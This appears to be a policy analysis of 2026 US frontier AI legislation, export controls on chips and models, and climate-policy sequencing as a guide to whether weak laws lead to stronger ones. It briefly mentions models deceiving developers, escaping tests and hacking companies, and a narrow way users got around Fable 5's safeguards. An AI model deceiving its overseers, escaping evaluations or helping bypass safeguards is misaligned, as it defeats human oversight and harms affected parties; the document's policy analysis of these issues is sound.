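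The draft's main additions responded to the weaknesses Bullock had found in the states. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety plans, which would have let it reject one like xAI's. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The auditors would judge whether a company had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

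But Bullock also noted that although CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, the draft did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the precautions inadequate. A company might pay for the audit and then ignore the auditor's criticism. In return for the new duties, the draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years.

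Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier section as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In a statement from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, said researchers and civil society groups had helped improve the bill. Several of the changes brought it closer to the newer state laws. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours, the same as in New York and Illinois, and the bill added a federal registry of developers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The list of incidents again included a model deceiving its developer. The bill also included an annual compliance audit, which Illinois had enacted 17 days earlier.

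The duties rose in three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every developer of a model above $10^{26}$ operations would publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also publish a safety plan, register and undergo the annual audit.
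- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed organization to assess its precautions continuously.

The third tier had a test that no state had adopted: assessors would judge whether precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own plan, and the answer depends heavily on how the assessors weigh a small chance of a huge loss.

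### Powers that no state law contained

The FRONTIER Act's largest addition was an emergency power. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so the government could stop a model for 135 days in a row before it had to make a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the daily penalty for breaking the reporting rules.

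The bill would have given the government a new power, but it would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, criticized how little the bill did to set up the office that would implement it.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led separate negotiations in September over a duty of care and a power to block releases. Stan reported that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had not published a text when the talks stalled later that month.

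In October, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It too contained a power to block models, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico noticed that the language mirrored SB 53. Those figures help define the risks that companies must describe and report in California, but Anthropic's draft used them as the threshold for blocking a model. A threshold that is reasonable for reporting may be very high for intervention, so copying a clause from a reporting law into a stronger law can narrow the stronger one.

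The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department's judgment. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he preferred the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research.

By December 4, members of Congress had drafted three stronger proposals. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Jacobs and Beyer, who had backed the transparency bill in March, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

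Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. Developers would have to meet government standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. By comparison, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask for figures on how much AI research happens without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

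| Proposal in 2026 | What it shares with state laws | Main new powers | Effect on state laws | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports | Minimum quality for plans; licensed auditors | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft; its frontier section became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The same, plus registration and annual audits | Emergency orders to suspend a model | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House; Trahan later revised it |
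| Senate draft, September | Unclear without a text | Duty of care; power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Outside assessment | A regulator that can block models | Leaves stronger laws alone | No formal Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety plans, incident reports | Government testing, binding standards, limits on the pace of development | Leaves stronger laws alone | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
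| MONITOR Act | Outside assessment | Approval before any release | Leaves stronger laws alone | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |

Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress.

### Did the state laws produce the stronger bills?

The shared wording proves that federal drafters used the state laws, but Congress might have done as much without them. A drafter who has already decided to regulate will look for a text that companies know and lawyers have checked. Having one probably saved time, and seven weeks from discussion draft to bill is very fast for Congress.

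The state laws also gave opponents of regulation a reason to negotiate. Obernolte had long wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and in 2025 he supported a ten-year moratorium on them that would have put almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He then spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Bullock describes the June draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted federal duties and Trahan accepted preemption. If there had been no state laws to override, or only unimportant ones, he would have had much less reason to offer her anything. This is probably the best evidence that the weak laws helped to produce a stronger bill, though the process was quite different from the usual account of a ratchet, in which experience with a first law teaches people that they need a second.

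The timing suggests other causes. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and the RAISE Act in December, but federal proposals did not become noticeably stronger that winter, when the administration was still trying to get rid of state laws. The change came after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. Officials who had dismissed such risks began to discuss government review before release. Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support the June draft, according to Bullock.

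Later sponsors gave similar reasons. In September, Schiff (2026) cited developers' loss of control over AI agents, unexpectedly fast progress and warnings from experts in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. When Jacobs released the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, she complained in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that companies were writing their own rules while their models escaped from tests and hacked other companies. Beyer also mentioned recent incidents. Politicians tend to explain a bill by whatever is in the news, so these statements may understate the slower influence of state law. But Jacobs and Beyer make an unusually useful comparison, because they proposed disclosure in March and binding standards in November, and California's law was in force throughout.

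The history of one provision supports this reading. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. In an analysis that runs to June 2026, CSIS found that none of the newer state bills it compared included this requirement, and concluded that the idea had lost traction. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress to require the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Because the states had already abandoned the requirement, the federal version cannot have grown out of the state laws by small steps.

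Ad hoc federal action had a separate effect on some legislators. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. Because executive officials were already deciding which models could go on sale, these legislators turned from whether Washington should have that power to which rules should govern it.

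Five Democratic senators made this argument in an August letter to the administration, writing that evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Schiff signed the letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), and four months later he introduced the bill that would require approval before release. The clause in the July FRONTIER Act that would have closed off other federal routes for restricting a model also looks like a reaction to the events of June, although the sponsors gave no reason for it in their summary.

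Executive action may even lead to audits before state laws do. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. The first Illinois audits can't begin until a year after that.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, too late to explain the June and July bills or the Senate talks. Their win may help explain why the December proposals no longer override state laws, since a Democrat who expects to be in the majority has less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican support. But the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Maloy said she wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Hashim had also argued in October, before the elections, that the summer's incidents had made stronger federal bills possible.

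Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a strong federal bill in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53, before any of the state laws had taken effect, so such bills did not depend on the state laws. But their bill lacked wider support. The most plausible account of 2026 is that the states supplied legislative text, a template for some of the audits and a reason to bargain, while Mythos, the incidents and the government's own improvised restrictions made more legislators willing to stop an AI model.

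### China and Britain

China also began with a filing requirement but moved to de facto licensing much faster, in 17 months. Rules that took effect in March 2022 made companies register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. In January 2023 the government extended registration to software that generates or alters images, audio and video. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023 and required both registration and a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for the authorities' approval before they launch such a service.

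Each set of rules used the registry that the first had created, which is close to what supporters of staged asks hope for. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, could write these rules with other ministries without winning a new legislative vote each time. Its main concern was control of public information, so the sequence is weak evidence of how a government comes to regulate catastrophic risk. China has kept adding rules. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and its Cybersecurity Law has included a provision on AI since January 2026. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

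Britain tried to start with a narrow statute. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms in the King's Speech of July 2024. Ministers then postponed the bill, and in 2025 they were considering a broader one that would also deal with copyright. By the end of that year, they had introduced neither. Because of the delay, the AI Security Institute still had to test frontier models by agreement with their developers, without a legal right to demand access.

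## What did starting with export controls lead to?

American limits on selling AI chips to China grew stricter from October 2022 to January 2025. The Trump administration then loosened them, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to writing some strict limits into law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to take two AI models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request. No statute required OpenAI or the developer of the two models to get approval before a release.

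### Why export controls came first

People who wanted export controls could rely on an existing law and agency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need a license to go abroad, and a bureau in the department already issued those licenses. The act also exempts these decisions from the usual public comment period and from the law that companies normally use to challenge a regulation in court. An export rule can therefore take effect on the day the department publishes it.

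Regulators also had few companies to supervise. As Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the most advanced chips, partners such as TSMC in Taiwan make them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies build the machines the factories need. China could not produce enough advanced chips of its own, so Washington's refusal to allow exports had real effects there.

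Both parties accepted the national security case for chip controls, and the AI industry was split. Chipmakers wanted to sell to China, but American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Chip controls also suited the annual defense bill, which has included most of the successful federal legislation on AI since late 2022, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

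The argument that made export controls popular was less useful in making the case for regulating American developers, and could even be used against it. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that when the White House drafted an order on testing frontier models in May 2026, the loudest public objection was that it would slow American companies in the race with China.

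### Four rounds of tightening

The controls began on August 26, 2022, when the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. On October 7, the Commerce Department published general rules. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. They also restricted sales of chipmaking machines.

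Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections that kept them outside the rules. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection limit and based its limits on a chip's total computing power and computing power per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. In December 2024 the department added advanced memory chips, more kinds of machines and about 140 companies to its controls.

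The Biden administration issued its last and broadest rule, known as the diffusion rule, a week before it left office in January 2025. Exporters would have needed a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies would have had easy terms, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and licenses for China would probably have been refused. The rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In 27 months, controls on certain chips for a few countries had grown into a worldwide system that included AI models.

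The system never took full effect. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed possibilities ranging from stricter worldwide licensing to new controls aimed only at smuggling hotspots.

### Bans and permissions

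The administration also changed its mind about particular chips. It banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December it announced it would permit sales of two far more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that strict controls had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers, and that the United States would have more influence if Chinese AI ran on American chips.

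In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned this policy into a rule. The department had presumed it would refuse licenses for these chips, but it would now consider each application. Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers screened their own users to keep the military out, and shipments of each chip could not exceed half its American sales. The Treasury would collect a 25% tariff. Khawam notes that even this cap would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, roughly twice the expected output of its own factories that year. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security doubted that anyone could verify the certifications once the chips were in China.

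| Chip | Purpose or position | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2022 | License required since 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | Designed to stay within the 2022 limits | Allowed until the rules of October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | Designed to stay within the 2023 limits | Allowed, then banned in April 2025, then allowed from July 2025 |
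| Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X | Far more powerful than the H20 | Refusal presumed until January 2026, then case by case |
| Nvidia Blackwell | One generation ahead of the H200 | Not allowed; Congress may forbid sales for at least 18 months |

Sales did not rise as much as the rule allowed. The Chinese government told companies not to buy the H20 and to pause H200 orders, perhaps to protect domestic chipmakers or to bargain for better chips. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

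### The response in Congress

Congress first tried to restrict exports with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the more ambitious AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. The committee's version would have forbidden the Commerce Department to license the most advanced chips for China and several other countries, with no exceptions. For chips like the H200, the department would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license, so that Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale.

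Congress has reviewed arms sales in this way since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against sales, but none has ultimately blocked a sale, because the president can veto a resolution. Khawam thinks the procedure still matters because officials often settle objections with committee leaders before they formally propose a sale. But that depends on cooperation, and the bill was meant to restrain an administration that disagreed with it.

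Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got the act into the Senate's defense bill in July. By then he was presenting it as support for the president, and his office wrote that it "codifies President Trump's restrictions" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Sacks, however, had replied "Correct" the previous winter to a post calling the bill an attack on presidential authority. In September Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

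On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. Faisal describes their terms:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review licenses for other advanced chips. It would also stop Chinese companies from using banned chips remotely in foreign data centers.
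- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with its chips into China.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules.

The provisions still needed final votes and the president's signature. Their chances were good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

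### A ratchet or a series of reversals?

The chip rules grew steadily stricter from 2022 to January 2025, as officials learned how companies were avoiding each rule and wrote the next one to stop them. But one administration wrote all of these rules, and it might have kept tightening them simply because it still wanted strict controls. The change of president was a better test of whether the first measures had made retreat harder. They had not made it much harder, since the new administration dropped the diffusion rule within four months and was permitting the H200 within a year.

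Like Biden's reporting duty, the export controls did not depend on a vote in Congress. This had made them attractive as a first ask, and it also made the reversals easy.

The early rules did influence later legislation. The committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act set lower limits for any chip first sold after January 1, 2026, to stop companies from designing another chip like the H20. Legislators could hardly have thought of that clause without seeing what Nvidia did in 2022 and 2023. The controls also had defenders in both parties willing to oppose the White House, although many of them would probably have been just as worried about China without the chip rules.

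The executive branch repeatedly reversed its rules, but Congress may be making the controls harder to undo. If the defense bill passes with the chip provisions, a president will no longer be able to permit Blackwell sales without Congress during the ban. Such a law has lasted before. In the defense bill for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons because it thought the executive had been too lenient with China, and it did not return the decision to the president until 2013. Khawam warns that a ban can outlast the reasons for it in this way.

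None of the chip bills would restrict American models, but export law reached those by another route.

### From chips to models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, about two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its model Mythos. Under the order, officials would develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose.

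White House officials had argued over the terms. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders. The earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some officials had wanted the testing to be compulsory, and that an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for a clause against licensing. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes that clause, which states that the section on model testing does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

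The clause did not limit other laws. Another part of the order preserved all existing agency powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, to the public on June 9. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

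On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign.

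The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company believed the problem was a narrow way around the safeguards, in which a user asked the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It wrote that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

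The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Fable 5 returned gradually, and the company could release Mythos 5 to American organizations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

On June 26, while the two models were still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the limited form the government had requested and told officials which partners would have it. Officials did not have to send OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, and Altman called the change "bad news". The administration agreed to a wider release on July 8, 12 days after the limited launch.

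The chip rules probably did not cause these events. Officials could have used the 2018 act against Anthropic even without them, and they acted because they feared hacking. The diffusion rule had at least treated model weights as needing an export license, but it covered sending them abroad, and Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet without ever receiving the weights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June order as the first known use of export powers of this kind.

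### The September accord

The administration's next step came on September 29, when Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They agreed that by December 31 each would set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to Stan (2026) in *White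 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The auditors may have little to assess at first, because a company must hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit. The accord has no penalty for missing a date, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

### Is this licensing without a statute?

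The argument that the arrangement is licensing began before the Commerce Department acted. On June 4, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observed that the order rejected licensing but built the "scaffolding" for a compulsory system. After the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a licensing regime that was involuntary in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the fullest case for this view.

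The Center for American Progress concedes that no single measure amounts to licensing. But together they let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. After the action against Anthropic, every developer knew what could happen if it refused a request.

The administration bases its answer on the text of its order, which Sacks wrote "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Some independent readers agreed at first. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found little appetite for regulation in the order. That was a reasonable reading, but it came before June 12, and the order's text cannot show what officials have done since.

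OpenAI's experience is the best evidence for de facto licensing. The company had a product ready, wanted to sell it, and waited until the government agreed. This shows that one company needed approval in practice for one release, but it is harder to tell whether every developer has needed it since then. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it. It was also unclear whether a developer in the framework could share its model with other governments.

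Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, expects the pressure to come mainly from federal purchasing. An agency that buys AI could give a higher score to companies that join the testing program, and later require all bidders to join. Contractors would pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it could reach a developer that never signs a federal contract.

Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, a program that checks the security of cloud services. It began in 2011 as White House guidance and soon became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. FedRAMP is an example of a modest measure growing stronger, though this took 11 years and the program applied to companies that already wanted federal business. She also describes how industry resistance narrowed a similar program for defense contractors and delayed it for years.

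### Speed, fairness and staying power

The government acted against Fable 5 about a day after Jassy's warning. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, acting that quickly would have been very valuable. But a statute can also allow quick action. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed emergency orders, with a right to a prompt hearing.

Anthropic had no such hearing. It had to answer a concern left unexplained in the letter, and it got its models back by negotiating. It could have sued on constitutional grounds or argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but the 2018 act bars the most common kind of challenge. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented", so a court would have had few earlier cases to guide it.

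The lack of procedure also made it hard to rule out bad motives. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had labeled it a supply chain risk, a decision a court temporarily blocked. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in the newsletter Transformer, mentioned the suspicion that officials were using export law to punish the company. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same powers to delay a competitor of a company his family had invested in. A published standard and a right to appeal would make such abuse easier to detect.

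Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to pass if the government published its test questions. Tillipman argues that the government could keep the questions and intelligence about threats classified while still publishing its general method and giving companies a way to challenge a decision. Instead, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. This is a particular problem for a staged strategy, because legislators are supposed to learn from the first measure before writing the next.

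The government also had little expertise. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and said that officials had not hired the experts they needed, PYMNTS reported.

Export law is an awkward basis for a permanent system because it can restrict only foreigners' access. The June order took Fable 5 away from Americans because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A developer that could reliably check users' nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans. A U.S. citizen who planned to misuse the model inside the United States would then still have access.

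All of these measures are easy to reverse. That helped in June, when a possibly mistaken decision lasted less than three weeks. But neither companies nor the public can rely on the measures, because the approval process may change without notice and this president or the next could drop the safeguards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release by statute, so ending the requirement would take another act of Congress.

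## Do weak first laws lead to stronger ones?

American AI rules are too few and too recent to show whether weak laws generally lead to stronger ones. Climate policy and tobacco control have longer records. Most of the large countries that put a price on carbon emissions had already adopted many easier measures, but no study has shown that the easier measures made the price possible. American states that barred their cities from passing strict tobacco rules often kept those bans for a decade or more, though campaigners removed many of them in states where they made this a priority.

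### How a first law could help

A law can create groups that benefit from it. If a state requires annual audits of AI developers, audit firms will hire specialists, oppose repeal, and perhaps lobby for audits of more companies. The political scientist Nina Kelsey coined the term "green spiral" for a similar process in climate policy. Subsidies help clean energy companies grow, the companies use their new influence to support stronger climate policy, and that policy helps them grow further. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, the law professor Eric Biber argues that governments should therefore begin with subsidies for particular industries, because climate policy starts out with powerful opponents and few powerful supporters.

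Officials also learn by running a modest program. California's Air Resources Board regulated smog for decades before it took on greenhouse gases, and by then it had an expert staff and a long working relationship with the legislature. Information from a first law may also strengthen the case for a second, as the crash reports did in the imaginary country with the drone problem. But reports can also show that a danger is smaller than people feared, and then the campaign for a stronger law ought to lose support.

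Paying to comply with a weak law can also lower a company's resistance to a stronger one. Suppose a full regime would cost a company $10 million, including $4 million for systems that track incidents. If a reporting law has already made the company pay for those systems, the full regime would cost only $6 million more.

Finally, governments copy each other. The federal Clean Air Act lets California seek permission to set stricter car emission standards than the national ones, and other states may then adopt California's. This has happened many times, and federal standards have risen as a result. When state rules differ, companies may also ask for a single national law, as they have with AI.

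### How a first law could get in the way

The public may stop pressing for action once a legislature has passed a first law. Legislators may also be reluctant to return to the subject. A committee that has spent a year negotiating a reporting law has other bills waiting, and members who took political risks to pass it may not want to take more.

Some companies support a weak rule because they can live with it, and then defend it against anything stronger. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of Washington State's law on facial recognition. In 2019 many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. Several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to saying they supported it, and Washington eventually passed a law with Microsoft's backing. By Brennan and colleagues' account, the law provided for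 optional audits and consultation, much less than a ban. They work at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on the industry, and they feared that a federal AI transparency law would undercut stronger state laws in the same way. The example shows why a company might back a weak rule, but not that Washington would have passed a ban without the weaker law.

A first law can also become obsolete. The three state AI laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once needed $10^{26}$ operations with about $4 \times 10^{24}$, and the laws would not cover the new model. Legislators can lower the threshold, but they have to notice the problem and win enough votes. The chemicals law of 1976 is the usual American example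 of a law that stayed in place long after its weaknesses were known.

Preemption is the most rigid of these obstacles, since even a large local majority cannot overcome it.

Some effects of a weak first law could either help or hinder a stronger one. A company that has paid for a reporting system may find the next rule cheaper to follow, or it may prefer to keep the rules it knows. Auditors would probably support a licensing law that relied on outside audits, but they might oppose one that had government employees do the testing. Much depends on whether the stronger law adds to what the first one created or replaces it.

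### Policy sequencing in Germany and California

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, proposed a framework for choosing early measures that clear the way for stricter ones. They had set it out at greater length in a working paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017). They describe four kinds of barrier to a strict climate policy:

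- **Cost.** Clean technology may be expensive, or the policy may be a wasteful way to cut emissions.
- **Distribution.** The companies that would lose are well organized, while the people who would gain are scattered or not yet born.
- **Institutions.** Agencies may lack expertise, and some officials or legislators may be able to veto the policy.
- **Free riding.** Other countries enjoy the benefits without paying, and polluting businesses may move there.

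The framework treats these barriers as bottlenecks. Let $b_i(t)$ be the strictest policy that barrier $i$ would allow at time $t$. The strictest policy a government can adopt is then

$$s(t) = \min_i b_i(t).$$

Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, cost limits a law's strictness to 3, the agency's expertise limits it to 5 and industry opposition limits it to 6. A subsidy that makes the technology cheaper and raises the cost limit to 8 would let the government move from 3 to 5, where expertise becomes the limit. Training the agency first would have left the government at 3. Similarly, if the obstacle to an AI licensing law is opposition from developers, incident reports could teach regulators a great deal without bringing the law any closer.

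The formula also allows for backsliding, since a measure that eases one barrier may worsen another. For example, a carbon price is a cheap way to reduce emissions, but it can turn voters against climate policy if they see their energy bills rise.

Germany, one of the paper's two cases, began in 2000 to guarantee renewable energy producers a fixed price for their electricity over many years. Solar power then needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. The guarantee created a protected market in which producers could learn. The cost of solar power fell steeply, although much of the later fall came from global markets. The payments also gave new manufacturers and investors a reason to defend the policy against the large utilities. In 2002 the government moved responsibility for renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had favored the established energy industry, to the environment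 ministry.

The surcharge on electricity bills that paid for Germany's policy rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013, and public criticism pushed the government to adopt cheaper methods, including auctions. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were at least partly exempt from the surcharge. These exemptions weakened the policy but probably helped it survive. Over the whole period, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 20% to 30%, and then set a goal of at least 80% by 2050.

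In California, agencies adopted several climate rules that the legislature later wrote into statute, which made them harder to undo. Congress never did the same for the federal AI reporting duty of 2023. California's earlier energy policies had also given utilities and renewable energy companies a stake in climate regulation. In 2010 these companies helped defeat a ballot initiative that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules.

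Pahle and colleagues chose two of the world's leading jurisdictions on climate policy, so their cases can show how a sequence might work but not how often one succeeds. Other governments may have taken similar first steps and gone no further. Pahle and colleagues write that anyone who claims a sequence worked must show that a barrier existed, explain how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a consequence, which they admit is very hard to do. Even California's adoption of emissions trading fits the model imperfectly, because it came from an official advisory team's recommendation rather than from problems with an earlier policy.

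The paper also reports some signs of lock-in. Governments often exempt old power plants from standards for new ones, and these exemptions are hard to remove. In Germany, subsidies had made the renewable energy industry a powerful supporter of climate policy, but anecdotal evidence suggested that the industry was resisting a stricter carbon price that would replace those subsidies.

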